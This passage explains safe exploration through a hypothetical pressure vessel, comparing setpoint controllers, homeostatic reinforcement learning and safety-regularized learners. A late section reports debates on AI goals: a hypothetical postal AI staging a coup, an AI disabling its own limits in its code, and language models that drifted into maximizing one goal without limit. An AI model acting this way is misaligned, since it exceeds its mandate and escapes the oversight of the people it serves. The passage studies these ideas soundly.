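The effect of each action shows up in the next measurement, which is why engineers call the arrangement a feedback loop.

The controller presses one of the vessel's three buttons: "up" if the error is positive, "down" if it is negative and "hold" if it is zero. Suppose the vessel is at 60 °C when a disturbance, such as a surge in the reaction, heats it to 70 °C. The error is 60 − 70 = −10, so the controller presses "down", and one step later the vessel is back at 60 °C. The controller does this without data from any burst. It assigns no value to any temperature, and nothing in its program represents that 100 °C is fatal.

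### The proportional and the proportional-integral rule

Suppose the vessel has a heater and a cooler with adjustable power instead of buttons. The controller's output u is then the number of degrees it adds or removes in one step. The proportional rule makes this output a fixed multiple of the error:

$$e_t=y^{*}-y_t,\qquad u_t=K_p\,e_t$$

Here y* is the setpoint, yₜ is the measured temperature and K_p is the gain. With a gain of 0.5, the controller halves the error at each step, so an initial error of −10 °C shrinks to −5, −2.5 and −1.25 °C as the temperature falls from 70 to 65, 62.5 and 61.25 °C. A gain of 1 would correct the whole error in one step. Above 1 the controller overshoots, and above 2 each swing is larger than the last. With a gain of 2.2, the temperature goes from 70 to 48, then to 74.4 and 42.7 °C.

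The proportional rule cannot fully correct a persistent disturbance. If the reaction adds 3 degrees at every step, the controller has to remove that much at every step, but it cools only while there is an error. With a gain of 0.5, the temperature settles at 66 °C, where the error of −6 produces 3 degrees of cooling per step.

The proportional-integral rule removes this leftover error by adding a second term, which grows with the sum of all errors so far:

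$$u_t=K_p\,e_t+K_i\sum_{j=0}^{t}e_j$$

With K_p = 0.5 and K_i = 0.1, the two rules respond to the same disturbance as follows:

| Step | Proportional | Proportional-integral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 °C | 60.0 °C |
| 1 | 63.0 °C | 63.0 °C |
| 3 | 65.3 °C | 64.4 °C |
| 5 | 65.8 °C | 63.5 °C |
| 10 | 66.0 °C | 60.9 °C |
| 20 | 66.0 °C | 60.0 °C |

By step 20 the errors add up to about −30, so the second term removes 3 degrees per step even though the current error is almost zero.

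This memory can also make the controller overshoot. Suppose the vessel starts at 0 °C, nothing disturbs it, and the heater can add at most 10 degrees per step. While the heater runs at its limit, the errors keep adding up, and the sum is still large when the temperature passes 60 °C. The controller therefore keeps heating, and the vessel reaches 89 °C before its temperature starts to fall. Engineers call this integral windup. A common remedy is to stop adding errors while the heater is at its limit, which lowers the peak in this example to about 62 °C.

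Many industrial controllers have a third term that responds to the error's rate of change. Nicolas Minorsky analysed the three-term rule in 1922, while designing automatic steering for the US Navy. He had noticed that a helmsman reacts to the present error, past errors and how fast the error is changing. In trials on the USS New Mexico, the first two terms kept the ship within 2 degrees of its course, and the third reduced the deviation to a sixth of a degree.

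### What "unlabelled" means

Temperature is an unlabelled variable for the controller because no reading has ever come with a reward or penalty to mark it as good or bad. The proportional rule keeps no record of past readings. The proportional-integral rule keeps a single number, which reflects how far and for how long the temperature was away from the setpoint, but not whether anything bad happened.

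But the designer has fixed the direction of every correction before the first step, so the controller cools the first time it measures 70 °C and would do the same at 80 or 90 °C. A learner without priors has no reason to prefer one button to another when it first reaches 70 °C.

The size of a proportional controller's correction depends only on the distance from the setpoint. If the setpoint is 60 °C, the error is 40 at 20 °C and −40 at 100 °C. The controller responds to both errors with equal force, even though the vessel is only cold at 20 °C and has burst at 100 °C.

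One could object that the setpoint is itself a label, since it ranks 60 °C above every other temperature. It does rank them, but the ranking comes from the designer, and no outcome has confirmed it. The setpoint is a prior. The designer of the vessel's controller has built in three things:

- **The variable to measure.** The engineer chose temperature, and the controller ignores everything else about the vessel.
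- **The setpoint.** The engineer may have chosen 60 °C because of what hot steel does, or because an old manual recommends it. The controller works the same way in either case.
- **Which action raises the variable and which lowers it.** If the output opens a cooling valve instead of turning up a heater, the engineer has to reverse its sign.

The rules with adjustable power also need values for the gains. Engineers usually start with approximate values and refine them by changing the setpoint and watching how the system responds. But the controller doesn't need a model that predicts the next temperature. It can press "down" at 70 °C without calculating that this will lower the temperature by 10 degrees.

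### A learner that gets its reward from a setpoint

The vessel's controller can correct an error with one press of a button. An animal short of water has to learn where streams are and find one. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) point out that feedback models of the body do not explain how a correction such as "go eat" becomes a strategy for an uncertain world. They add that reinforcement-learning models explain how strategies develop, but not where the reward comes from.

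Their theory takes the reward from the setpoint. The animal's internal state H has one coordinate for each variable that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, and H* is the setpoint. The drive D measures how far the two are apart:

$$D(H_t)=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h_i^{*}-h_{i,t}\right|^{n}\right)^{1/m}$$

The numbers m and n determine how steeply the drive rises. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. An outcome that changes the internal state by Kₜ earns a reward equal to the resulting fall in drive:

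$$r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)$$

If a vessel has a setpoint of 60 °C and a drive equal to the distance from that setpoint, cooling it from 80 to 70 °C earns 20 − 10 = 10 points, and heating it from 60 to 70 °C loses 10. The original vessel learner received rewards of 7, 8 and 9 as the temperature rose, whereas this one loses 10 points at every step up.

The learner still has to find out what the buttons do:

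| | Setpoint controller | Homeostatic learner | Learner without priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which variable matters | Built in | Built in | Unknown |
| Its setpoint | Built in | Built in | None |
| Which action raises or lowers it | Built in | Learned by trying | Learned by trying |

### Why seeking reward and staying near the setpoint coincide

Keramati and Gutkin first stated the theory in 2011, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*. Its central result is that a policy that earns the most discounted reward also keeps the discounted sum of deviations as small as possible. The proof takes a path of w steps that ends at the setpoint, and defines two sums:

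$$SDD=\sum_{t=0}^{w-1}\gamma^{t}D(H_{t+1}),\qquad SDR=\sum_{t=0}^{w-1}\gamma^{t}\left[D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})\right]$$

SDD adds up the drives along the path, and SDR adds up the rewards. Each intermediate drive appears twice in SDR, once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor γ. Collecting these terms gives

$$SDR=D(H_0)+(\gamma-1)\,SDD$$

The starting drive D(H₀) is the same for every path, and γ − 1 is negative when γ is below 1, so the path with the smallest sum of drives has the largest sum of rewards.

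Suppose the vessel starts at 80 °C, the setpoint is 60 °C and γ is 0.9:

| Path | Sum of discounted drives | Sum of discounted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 70, 60 | 10 | 19 |
| 80, 80, 70, 60 | 29 | 17.1 |
| 80, 90, 80, 70, 60 | 56.1 | 14.39 |

In every row the reward equals 20 minus a tenth of the summed drives. The direct path wins on both measures.

The result depends on discounting. With γ = 1, each of the three paths earns 20 points, because the learner recovers on the way down whatever it lost on the way up. Keramati and Gutkin note that a learner that doesn't discount would value a policy with life-threatening deviations as highly as one that takes the shortest path, provided both end in the same state. They propose this as a reason animals discount future rewards.

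"Stability" in this proof means a small sum of deviations. The theorem compares complete paths and does not cover what happens while a learner is still searching for the best one.

### What the shape of the drive explains

When n is greater than m and m is greater than 1, the theory reproduces several patterns in animal behaviour. For example, if n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its deviation. Cooling the vessel from 80 to 70 °C then earns 400 − 100 = 300 points, while cooling it from 70 to 60 °C earns only 100. Similarly, food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

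An unrelated need reduces the reward. If an animal lacks two units of water and nothing else, drinking one unit earns 4 − 1 = 3 points. If it also lacks two units of food, the same drink earns √32 − √17, or about 1.5 points.

The squared drive also makes the learner averse to risk. Two steps at 70 °C give a total drive of 200, while one step at 80 °C and one at 60 °C give 400, although the average temperature is the same. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent could move between two compartments that offered the same average amount of energy, and it learned to prefer the one where the amount varied less.

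Unlike a simple feedback controller, a learner can also act before there is any error. In a 1980 experiment, rats received the same signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to heat up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that could either warm up or do nothing after such a signal. Averaged over 500 agents, they chose to warm up more and more often, because it kept the later deviation from the setpoint small.

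For the vessel, the signal might be a bell that rings just before a surge adds 10 degrees. A learner could press "down" during the surge and keep the temperature at 60 °C, whereas the controller would press "down" only after measuring 70 °C.

The reward in this theory depends on an estimate of how food will change the animal's internal state, because the animal tastes the food long before digestion changes that state. According to Keramati and Gutkin, the link between reward and stability holds only if the estimate is unbiased. They model very tasty food by adding a bonus T to the reward. If drive is the squared distance from the setpoint and food moves the animal's state by K, the animal then eats as if its setpoint were T/(2K) higher. If K is 10 and T is 200, the shift is 10 units.

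Some biologists doubt that the body stores setpoints at all. They think a variable such as body weight settles where opposing influences balance. Similarly, if a heater adds 6 °C to a vessel at each step and the vessel loses a tenth of its temperature, it settles at 60 °C without a thermometer or a controller. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can describe such a system by an energy function with its lowest point at 60, and that this function serves as the drive. But this equivalence is mathematical and doesn't show whether an animal's brain contains a reference value.

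### Simulated bodies that keep changing

In the 2014 theory the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that has reached its setpoint could stop acting for good. Real bodies use up water and energy even at rest. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, therefore let the internal state drift continuously. The reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive d falls, and the link between reward and stability becomes

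$$r(t)=-\frac{d}{dt}\,d(\delta_t),\qquad V^{\pi}=d(\delta_t)+\ln(\gamma)\,J^{\pi}$$

Here δ is the deviation from the setpoint, V is the value of policy π, and J is the discounted future drive. For γ = 0.9, ln γ is about −0.105, close to the factor of −0.1 in the step-by-step version. This proof doesn't require the path to end at the setpoint.

The simulated agent moved around a closed area with hidden resources at fixed places. It could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep. Muscle fatigue stopped it first from running and then from walking, and when it was severely short of sleep, it could only sleep. One neural network learned how actions changed the agent's body and surroundings, and another learned to estimate J. The agent followed an epsilon-greedy rule, usually choosing the action with the lowest predicted drive.

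Although Laurencon and colleagues describe this agent as starting with "zero knowledge", it senses its deviations from the setpoints and knows the drive function from the beginning. It can therefore calculate how bad an internal state would be without ever having been in it, but it does not know which actions lead there.

After training, the agent could find the resources and choose the one it needed. The evidence is a set of maps of the learned function J, which predicts less future drive near the resource the agent is short of. The experiment did not measure how often an agent would have died on the way.

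Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) describe the early phase in more detail in a follow-up, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*. Their agent had two resources, with setpoints of 1 and 2, and began with very little of either. While it explored, both levels fell below zero, which the researchers call a "shock state". After about 3,000 steps neither level fell below 1 again, and by 14,000 steps the agent walked straight to whichever resource it lacked. About 30 per cent of its actions were exploratory. The levels eventually stayed near their setpoints, but a real body could not hold a negative amount of food and recover.

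*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews progress on the approach. Researchers have combined it with deep neural networks, so that agents can work from camera images and control continuous movements, and have tried it on a physical robot. In some simulations, agents rewarded only for keeping their internal state stable learned to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food.

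The review also describes a simulated animal that hears a bell before a cold spell. At first its temperature repeatedly drops below the setpoint. Later it shivers as soon as the bell rings, but not when there is no bell. A learner of this kind may even accept a larger error for a while. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, in which body temperature rises above normal while the body fights an infection. A controller that regulated temperature alone would work against the fever.

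*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) extends the theory to several agents. It uses the same reward, multiplied by a constant, and in one condition lets each agent observe its partner's internal state as well as its own.

Exploration is harder to schedule when an agent has several needs. For example, an agent that has found water must keep returning to it while it searches for food. Yoshida and colleagues suggest starting from model-based methods and adapting them to rewards that depend on the agent's internal state. One of the two methods they cite, R-MAX, bursts the original vessel.

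## Does a setpoint solve the exploration problem?

A controller with a setpoint of 60 °C keeps the vessel whole without ever having learned from a burst. A learner without priors bursts the vessel because nothing warns it beforehand. It is tempting to conclude that the designer should replace the reward with a setpoint. The argument goes like this:

1. The controller has an error to work with from its first measurement, so it doesn't have to wait for a penalty.
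2. Its actions make the error smaller.
3. Dangerous states lie far from the setpoint.
4. So the controller keeps away from dangerous states without having seen any harm.

The three premises are true for the vessel in the last section because an engineer chose the right number, connected the right wires and measured the right quantity.

### Where the error comes from

With a setpoint of 60 °C, the controller has an error signal from the first step. At 70 °C the error is −10, even if the vessel has never burst. This is a real advantage over a penalty that arrives only with the burst. But the error measures the distance from a number that somebody entered. If the engineer enters 100, the error at 60 °C is 40, and the controller presses "up" four times, bringing the error to zero in the same step in which the vessel bursts.

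A sensible engineer wouldn't enter 100 but might choose 90, since holding there earns 9 points a step instead of 6. However, 90 leaves no room for a surge of 10 degrees. To choose between 60 and 90, the engineer has to know roughly where the danger begins and how large the surges get. The controller can't find out either. If the vessel is the stronger one of world B, a setpoint of 60 loses 4 points at every step forever, and no reading at 60 °C will show that the vessel could safely run hotter.

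The error also depends on the thermometer. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series of blog posts that explains the mind in terms of control systems, describes an old thermostat with a metal coil as its sensor. If someone ties the coil so that it always reads 60 °F and the setpoint is 72 °F, the thermostat heats the house as hard as it can until it breaks or somebody releases the coil. Similarly, if a vessel's thermometer is stuck at 50 °C, the controller presses "up" at every step and, starting from 60 °C, bursts the vessel on the fourth press.

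### Which way is down?

Suppose an electrician has swapped the wires for "up" and "down". A surge heats the vessel to 70 °C, and the controller presses "down", which raises the temperature. The vessel goes to 80, 90 and 100 °C and bursts on the third step. The error grows from −10 to −20 to −30, but the controller makes the same wrong press each time. The proportional rule also fails. With a gain of 0.5 and a reversed sign, each correction increases the deviation by half, so it goes from 10 to 15, 22.5 and 33.75 degrees and passes the bursting point of 40 on the fourth step.

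Until the surge came, the fault was invisible. At exactly 60 °C both wirings give "hold".

Even a correctly wired controller can increase the error, because of integral windup. If the vessel starts at 0 °C again, but with a setpoint of 70 °C, the proportional-integral controller from the last section is still heating at full power when the vessel reaches 90 °C, and the next step takes the vessel to 100 °C.

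### Danger that the thermometer doesn't show

A dangerous state may match the setpoint in one variable and be far from it in another. If a vessel's outlet clogs and pressure builds while the temperature stays at the 60 °C setpoint, the temperature controller's error is zero, so it keeps its output unchanged until the vessel bursts.

A dangerous state can also lie between the starting state and the setpoint. Suppose the vessel starts at 20 °C and contains a mixture that decomposes violently at 40 °C. The controller heats it through 30 °C to 40 °C, reducing the error at each step as it should. The dangerous temperature is closer to the setpoint than the harmless starting temperature.

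### Controllers that don't know which way to push

Control theorists have studied the swapped wires in a general form. Let x be the deviation from the setpoint and u the controller's output. The deviation changes according to

$$\dot x = a\,x + b\,u$$

where a says how fast the deviation grows by itself and b says what the output does to it. The controller knows neither number, not even the sign of b. In 1983 the control theorist Stephen Morse conjectured that no controller with only one internal variable could stabilize every system of this kind. The mathematician Roger Nussbaum found one that does, in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983).

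A common later version of his idea is

$$u = k^2\cos(k)\,x,\qquad \dot k = x^2$$

The internal variable k starts at zero and grows as long as the deviation x is not zero. As k grows, cos k changes sign repeatedly, so the controller pushes one way and then the other, and the factor k² makes the pushes stronger. Once a push is strong enough and in the right direction, x shrinks to zero and k stops growing.

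To see why this must happen, multiply the first equation by 2x and integrate. The result is

$$x(t)^2 = x(0)^2 + 2\int_0^{k(t)}\left(a+b\,\kappa^2\cos\kappa\right)d\kappa$$

The left side can't be negative. But as k grows, the integral swings further and further in both directions, whatever the sign of b, and would eventually make the right side negative. So k can't grow without limit, as it would if the deviation persisted.

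Nikitin and Pratzel-Wolters (1991), in *Multiparameter, polynomial adaptive stabilizers*, describe the known controllers for this problem as combinations of a high-gain adaptation rule with some switching. In other words, they find the right direction by trying the wrong one. The proof says that the deviation ends at zero. It doesn't limit how large the deviation gets first, and for the vessel that can be worked out. Suppose that a is zero, the vessel starts at 70 °C, the controller measures deviations in tens of degrees, and its first push goes the wrong way:

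| Strength of the heater (b) | Highest temperature before the rule reverses |
|---|---|
| 2 | 77 °C |
| 10 | 92 °C |
| 20 | 104 °C |

In the equation, the temperature returns to 60 °C in all three cases, but in the last one the real vessel bursts. The controller can't tell the cases apart in advance because it doesn't know b. According to Brogliato (1992), the main drawback of schemes based on Nussbaum's method is "quite violent" behaviour on the way to the setpoint.

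### Experimenting on purpose

With three buttons, a controller could press one and reverse if the error grows. This works after a surge to 70 °C, since a wrong first press raises the temperature to 80 °C and the next two presses return it to 60 °C. After a surge to 90 °C, however, a wrong first press bursts the vessel. The controller should therefore learn which way each button moves the temperature before a surge happens. But at 60 °C there is no error to correct, so a controller that only corrects errors will hold there and learn nothing about the other two buttons.

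The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum developed the theory of this problem in 1960. He called it dual control, because a controller that doesn't know its system must both control it as well as it can with what it knows and experiment in order to control it better later. These two tasks can conflict. For example, a driver in an unfamiliar car has reason to test the brakes, but doing so makes the journey less smooth. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming can in principle calculate the best balance between the two tasks. The calculation is often impractical, so engineers have devised approximations.

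A dual controller might press one of the vessel's buttons at 60 °C although nothing is wrong. The press moves the temperature 10 degrees off the setpoint for one step and shows which button heats and which cools. If a surge later takes the vessel to 90 °C, the controller can press the button that cools it, whereas a controller that never tested the buttons has an even chance of pressing the one that bursts the vessel.

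The test is harmless only because 50 and 70 °C are harmless and one press moves the temperature by just 10 degrees, which somebody has to know beforehand. A controller that has to learn by experiment what an engineer would normally specify faces the same trade-off between exploring and exploiting as the learner.

### A learner whose best reward is zero

A designer can also keep the learner and change the reward to

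$$r=-(T-60)^2$$

where T is the new temperature. This is a simpler relative of the homeostatic reward, which pays for each reduction in the deviation. The learner now receives 0 at 60 °C, −100 at 70, −400 at 80 and −900 at 90. The rewards now get worse towards the burst instead of better, and a learner that fits a parabola expects −1,600 at 100 °C before it has ever been there.

Zero is also the highest possible reward. Once the learner has tried all three buttons at 60 °C, "hold" is worth 0, the other two are worth less, and no untried action at another temperature can be worth more than 0. So the learner has no lasting reason to explore, unlike the optimistic learner at 90 °C in the original task.

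The problem arises before the learner has tried the actions. Suppose all Q-values start at 0 and the learner always takes the action with the highest value, breaking ties at random. Since every reward is now zero or less, these starting values are optimistic. As in the original task, one run in 81 goes straight to 100 °C because the first presses at 60, 70, 80 and 90 °C all happen to be "up".

The chance that it bursts the vessel at some point is much higher, at 1 in 8. At 60 °C, the value of "hold" stays at 0, tied with the untried "up", so the learner eventually presses "up" and reaches 70 °C. There, the value of "hold" falls below zero after one press, so the learner soon moves, and it is equally likely to try "up" or "down" first. The same is true at 80 and 90 °C, so the chance that it tries "up" first at all three temperatures is ½ × ½ × ½. If it tries "down" first at any of them, it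 returns to 60 °C and never climbs again, because "up" now has a negative value there.

If a designer adds permanent random exploration, the burst is certain to happen eventually, but it takes a long time. If one press in ten is random and the learner already knows how to return to 60 °C from every temperature, it takes about 730,000 steps on average to reach 100 °C, or 17 months at one press a minute. The original learner, holding at 90 °C with the same amount of randomness, lasted 30 minutes.

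### What the shape contributes and what the number contributes

These examples differ in both the shape of the reward and what the learner knows about the buttons, so the table separates the two. None of the four learners knows about the burst, and all of them value untried actions optimistically. Only those in the right-hand column know the formula for the reward.

| | Has to find out what the buttons do | Knows what the buttons do |
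|---|---|---|
| Reward rises with temperature | Bursts the vessel for certain | Bursts it on the fourth press |
| Reward is highest at 60 °C | Bursts it with probability 1/8 | Stays at 60 °C |

Knowing what the buttons do removes the learner's remaining risk if the reward peaks at 60 °C and surges stay small, but if the reward rises with temperature, it only makes the learner reach the burst sooner.

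The setpoint reward protects the vessel because its target is 60 °C, and the mathematics of setpoints doesn't supply that number. The formula −(T − 100)² has the same shape, with a best value that the learner can reach and falling rewards on both sides, but it gives −900 at 70 °C, −400 at 80 °C and −100 at 90 °C. These rewards lead the learner to the burst even more strongly than the original ones did.

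### The mouse with two levers

Slime Mold Time Mold make a larger claim for setpoints and argue that minds don't work with reward or value at all. In their main example, which is similar to the vessel, a mouse lives in a cage with an unsteady temperature. A red lever warms the cage and a blue one cools it.

Suppose the mouse learns from reward and punishment. The cage is too hot, it tries the red lever, things get worse, and red gets a value of −1. Blue brings relief and gets +1. The mouse then keeps pressing blue, because blue has always been rewarding, until the cage is too cold. Pressing blue is now punished, and its value falls to 0. The mouse stays cold and presses neither lever, because blue is worth 0 and red is worth −1.

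In the blog's alternative, the mouse has "governors", control systems that each keep one variable near a setpoint. Each governor records what each lever does to its variable. The blue lever lowers the temperature whether the mouse is hot or cold, so the mouse has to learn this only once. When governors call for different actions, they compete for control of the mouse's behaviour, and those with larger errors have more influence.

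The frozen mouse is a fair objection to a learner that keeps a single value per lever, but a table of Q-values has separate entries for "blue when hot" and "blue when cold". Slime Mold Time Mold anticipate this and reply that the mouse would need thousands of entries and couldn't apply what it learned in one situation to another. The vessel learner with a pressure gauge showed this weakness when it burst ten vessels, but the weakness comes from using a table, not from learning by reward. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, makes a similar point in a reply to the series. He argues that the brain can predict that a lever will bring relief from cold, and can value that relief. He sees no paradox in eating being pleasant when one is hungry and unpleasant when one is full, because eating when hungry and eating when full are different things.

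How the mouse learns what the levers do matters more for safe exploration, and on either account it learns by pressing them. When it first pressed the red lever, the cage was already too hot, and the press made it hotter. If the cage had been one step below a lethal temperature, that press would have killed the mouse even though its governors were working perfectly.

Slime Mold Time Mold say that governors predict, so the pain governor can oppose touching a hot stove before the person burns a hand. In the vessel, a temperature governor that had learned what "up" does could oppose it at 90 °C, because the error would grow from 30 to 40 degrees. A damage governor couldn't, because damage is zero at every temperature up to 90 °C, which gives it no basis for predicting damage at 100 °C. Prediction protects the vessel when the controlled variable changes before the harm occurs, a condition the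 strain-gauge methods also needed.

The series treats curiosity as a special drive that favours the actions whose consequences the governors predict with the least certainty. On its own, this drive would work like a novelty bonus and take the vessel to 100 °C. The blog adds that spare energy is worth using on things that are "probably safe", but it doesn't explain how a mind that has never tried them could tell whether they are.

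Slime Mold Time Mold also suggest that correcting errors produces happiness, and that a lack of happiness signals that the current strategy is failing and something new should be tried. A controller with swapped wires could use such a signal, since its errors only grow. Nussbaum's rule does something similar when it reverses direction because a deviation persists. But this signal would prompt experiments when the system is already far from its setpoint, where one wrong press can do the most harm. Spending spare energy on experiments means running them when all is well, as a dual controller would at 60 °C, which is clearly the better time for the vessel.

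### Is an AI that minimizes errors safer?

The series also applies its theory to artificial intelligence. Slime Mold Time Mold hold that agents which maximize reward are inherently dangerous because their designers almost always specify a slightly different goal from the one they meant, complex goals are hard to check, and, most seriously, no amount of reward is ever enough. An agent that drives errors to zero can stop when it gets there. If a postal service built such an AI to minimize delivery times, it might stage a coup to prevent anyone from sending packages, but it would then stop. The blog makes an exception for setpoints on rates of change, since a greenhouse AI that had to double the number of plants every week would grow without limit.

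This chapter doesn't mention exploration. The vessel burst because the original learner pressed "up" at 90 °C when it couldn't predict the result, not because it was insatiable, since it never sought more than 10 points a step. The chapter lists wild oscillation and "exploding" among the usual failures of control systems and treats them as tolerable because they don't destroy the universe, but an explosion would still harm somebody standing next to the vessel, which is the harm at issue here.

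Byrnes answers that the contrast between maximizing and minimizing is irrelevant, because maximizing X is the same as minimizing −X. He is right mathematically, since a learner that maximizes −(T − 60)² presses the same buttons as one that minimizes (T − 60)². If setpoints make an agent safer, it must be because the agent can reach its goal and stop. Byrnes discusses this as the difference between solvable and open-ended problems, and has two objections. A designer who wants a limited goal may produce an open-ended one by accident. Also, some people want open-ended AI because they are trying to build systems that can earn a billion dollars by creative planning, and a system that stops when things are good enough won't do that.

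He doubts that a "lazy" AI would stay lazy, since switching off the laziness in its own code would take little effort and bring a small gain. He also disputes the blog's claim that people and animals, which run on control systems, don't spend their free time gathering power. His counterexample is Joe, a startup founder. A mob boss credibly threatens to murder Joe's children in ten years. Joe will now collect money, befriend the police chief and avoid anything that might make him care less, although his innate drives haven't changed.

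Byrnes's reply mentions exploration only briefly, as a requirement of open-ended tasks, but his point about demand also applies to the vessel. The controller at 60 °C is safe partly because it never tries 90 °C, which would earn more points. A plant owner who wants those extra points needs a system that explores, so for that owner the setpoint hasn't solved the exploration problem.

Roland Pihlakas, another participant in these discussions, accepts that goals need an "enough" and wants AI systems to have several of them at once. In his simplest formula, each goal i has a target and a weight w:

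$$r=-\sum_i w_i\,(\text{target}_i-\text{actual}_i)^2$$

As with the squared drive, the penalty for one large deviation is greater than the combined penalty for two deviations half its size. The agent therefore has reason not to sacrifice one goal to perfect another, and it has little left to do when all its goals are near their targets.

A second goal, for pressure, would deal with the vessel's clogged outlet if the designer had thought of pressure. Each further goal needs its own variable and target, so the list covers only the dangers somebody foresaw. An agent with ten targets and three unnamed buttons still has to press the buttons to find out what they do. Stating a target also doesn't ensure that a system will act on it. When Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose tested language models on long tasks with such goals, the models often balanced the goals well at first, but in some runs they later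 began to maximize one without limit and usually didn't recover.

### Adding a learner to a controller

An experiment from 2024 comes close to testing these distinctions. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, wanted a learner that could start work on a new patient or a real reactor without a single failure. They used four simulated tasks: a simple and a detailed model of a diabetic's blood sugar, a chemical reactor, and a pole balanced on a cart. In all four the reward is highest at a target. For the reactor it is

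$$r=-100\,(C_B-0.6)^2$$

where C_B is the concentration of a chemical, and leaving the safe range costs a further 10,000 points. An episode ends in failure as soon as any safety limit is crossed. The reactor has limits for temperature as well, which the squared term ignores.

Their method, RL-AR, runs a controller and a learner side by side and mixes their proposals:

$$a=\beta(s)\,a_{\text{controller}}+\left(1-\beta(s)\right)a_{\text{learner}}$$

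The weight β starts at 0.999 or more in every state. If the controller's action is to cool the vessel by 5 degrees and the untrained learner's is to heat it by 10, the combined action cools it by 4.985 degrees. As the learner gains experience in a state, the algorithm shifts β towards the mixture with the highest estimated reward there. β stays close to 1 in rarely visited states.

Unlike a thermostat, the controller contains the safety limits and an approximate model of the system. At each step, it predicts up to 100 steps ahead, searches for the best sequence of actions that breaks no limit, and carries out only the first action.

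Tian and colleagues counted failures in the first 100 training episodes, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Blood sugar, simple | Blood sugar, detailed | Reactor | Pole on cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner alone (SAC) | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| Learner that adds corrections to the controller (RPL) | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
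| Constrained learner (CPO) | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100 | 21.8 |
| Learner that edits unsafe actions (SEditor) | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |

SAC, a standard learning algorithm, had a target in its reward in every task but still failed in almost every reactor episode. So a setpoint in the reward, without knowledge of how the system responds, didn't prevent accidents. The RPL method started from the same safe controller, but nothing limited its corrections, and they caused failures in all four tasks.

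Only some of the methods had the approximate model, which could have made the comparison unfair. Tian and colleagues therefore trained SAC, CPO and SEditor in a simulator built from that model before running them on the true system. This made failures less frequent but did not eliminate them, except for SEditor in the simple blood-sugar task.

The controller alone was as safe as RL-AR, but it never improves. After training, RL-AR earned clearly more reward than the controller, beat SAC in three tasks and roughly matched it in the fourth. SOOPER, a 2026 method that hands control back to a prior policy instead of mixing it with the learned policy, also improved on its starting policy.

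RL-AR's safety depends on how well its approximate model fits the patient. In the simple blood-sugar task, Tian and colleagues varied two rates that determine how quickly insulin and its effect fade, to imitate patients who differ from the one in the model. RL-AR had no failures when the differences were moderate, but failures appeared when both rates were about three-eighths of the modelled values or lower. The controller caused all of these failures by acting on wrong predictions. The learner eventually took over and corrected the doses, but only after the simulated patient's blood sugar had left the safe range.
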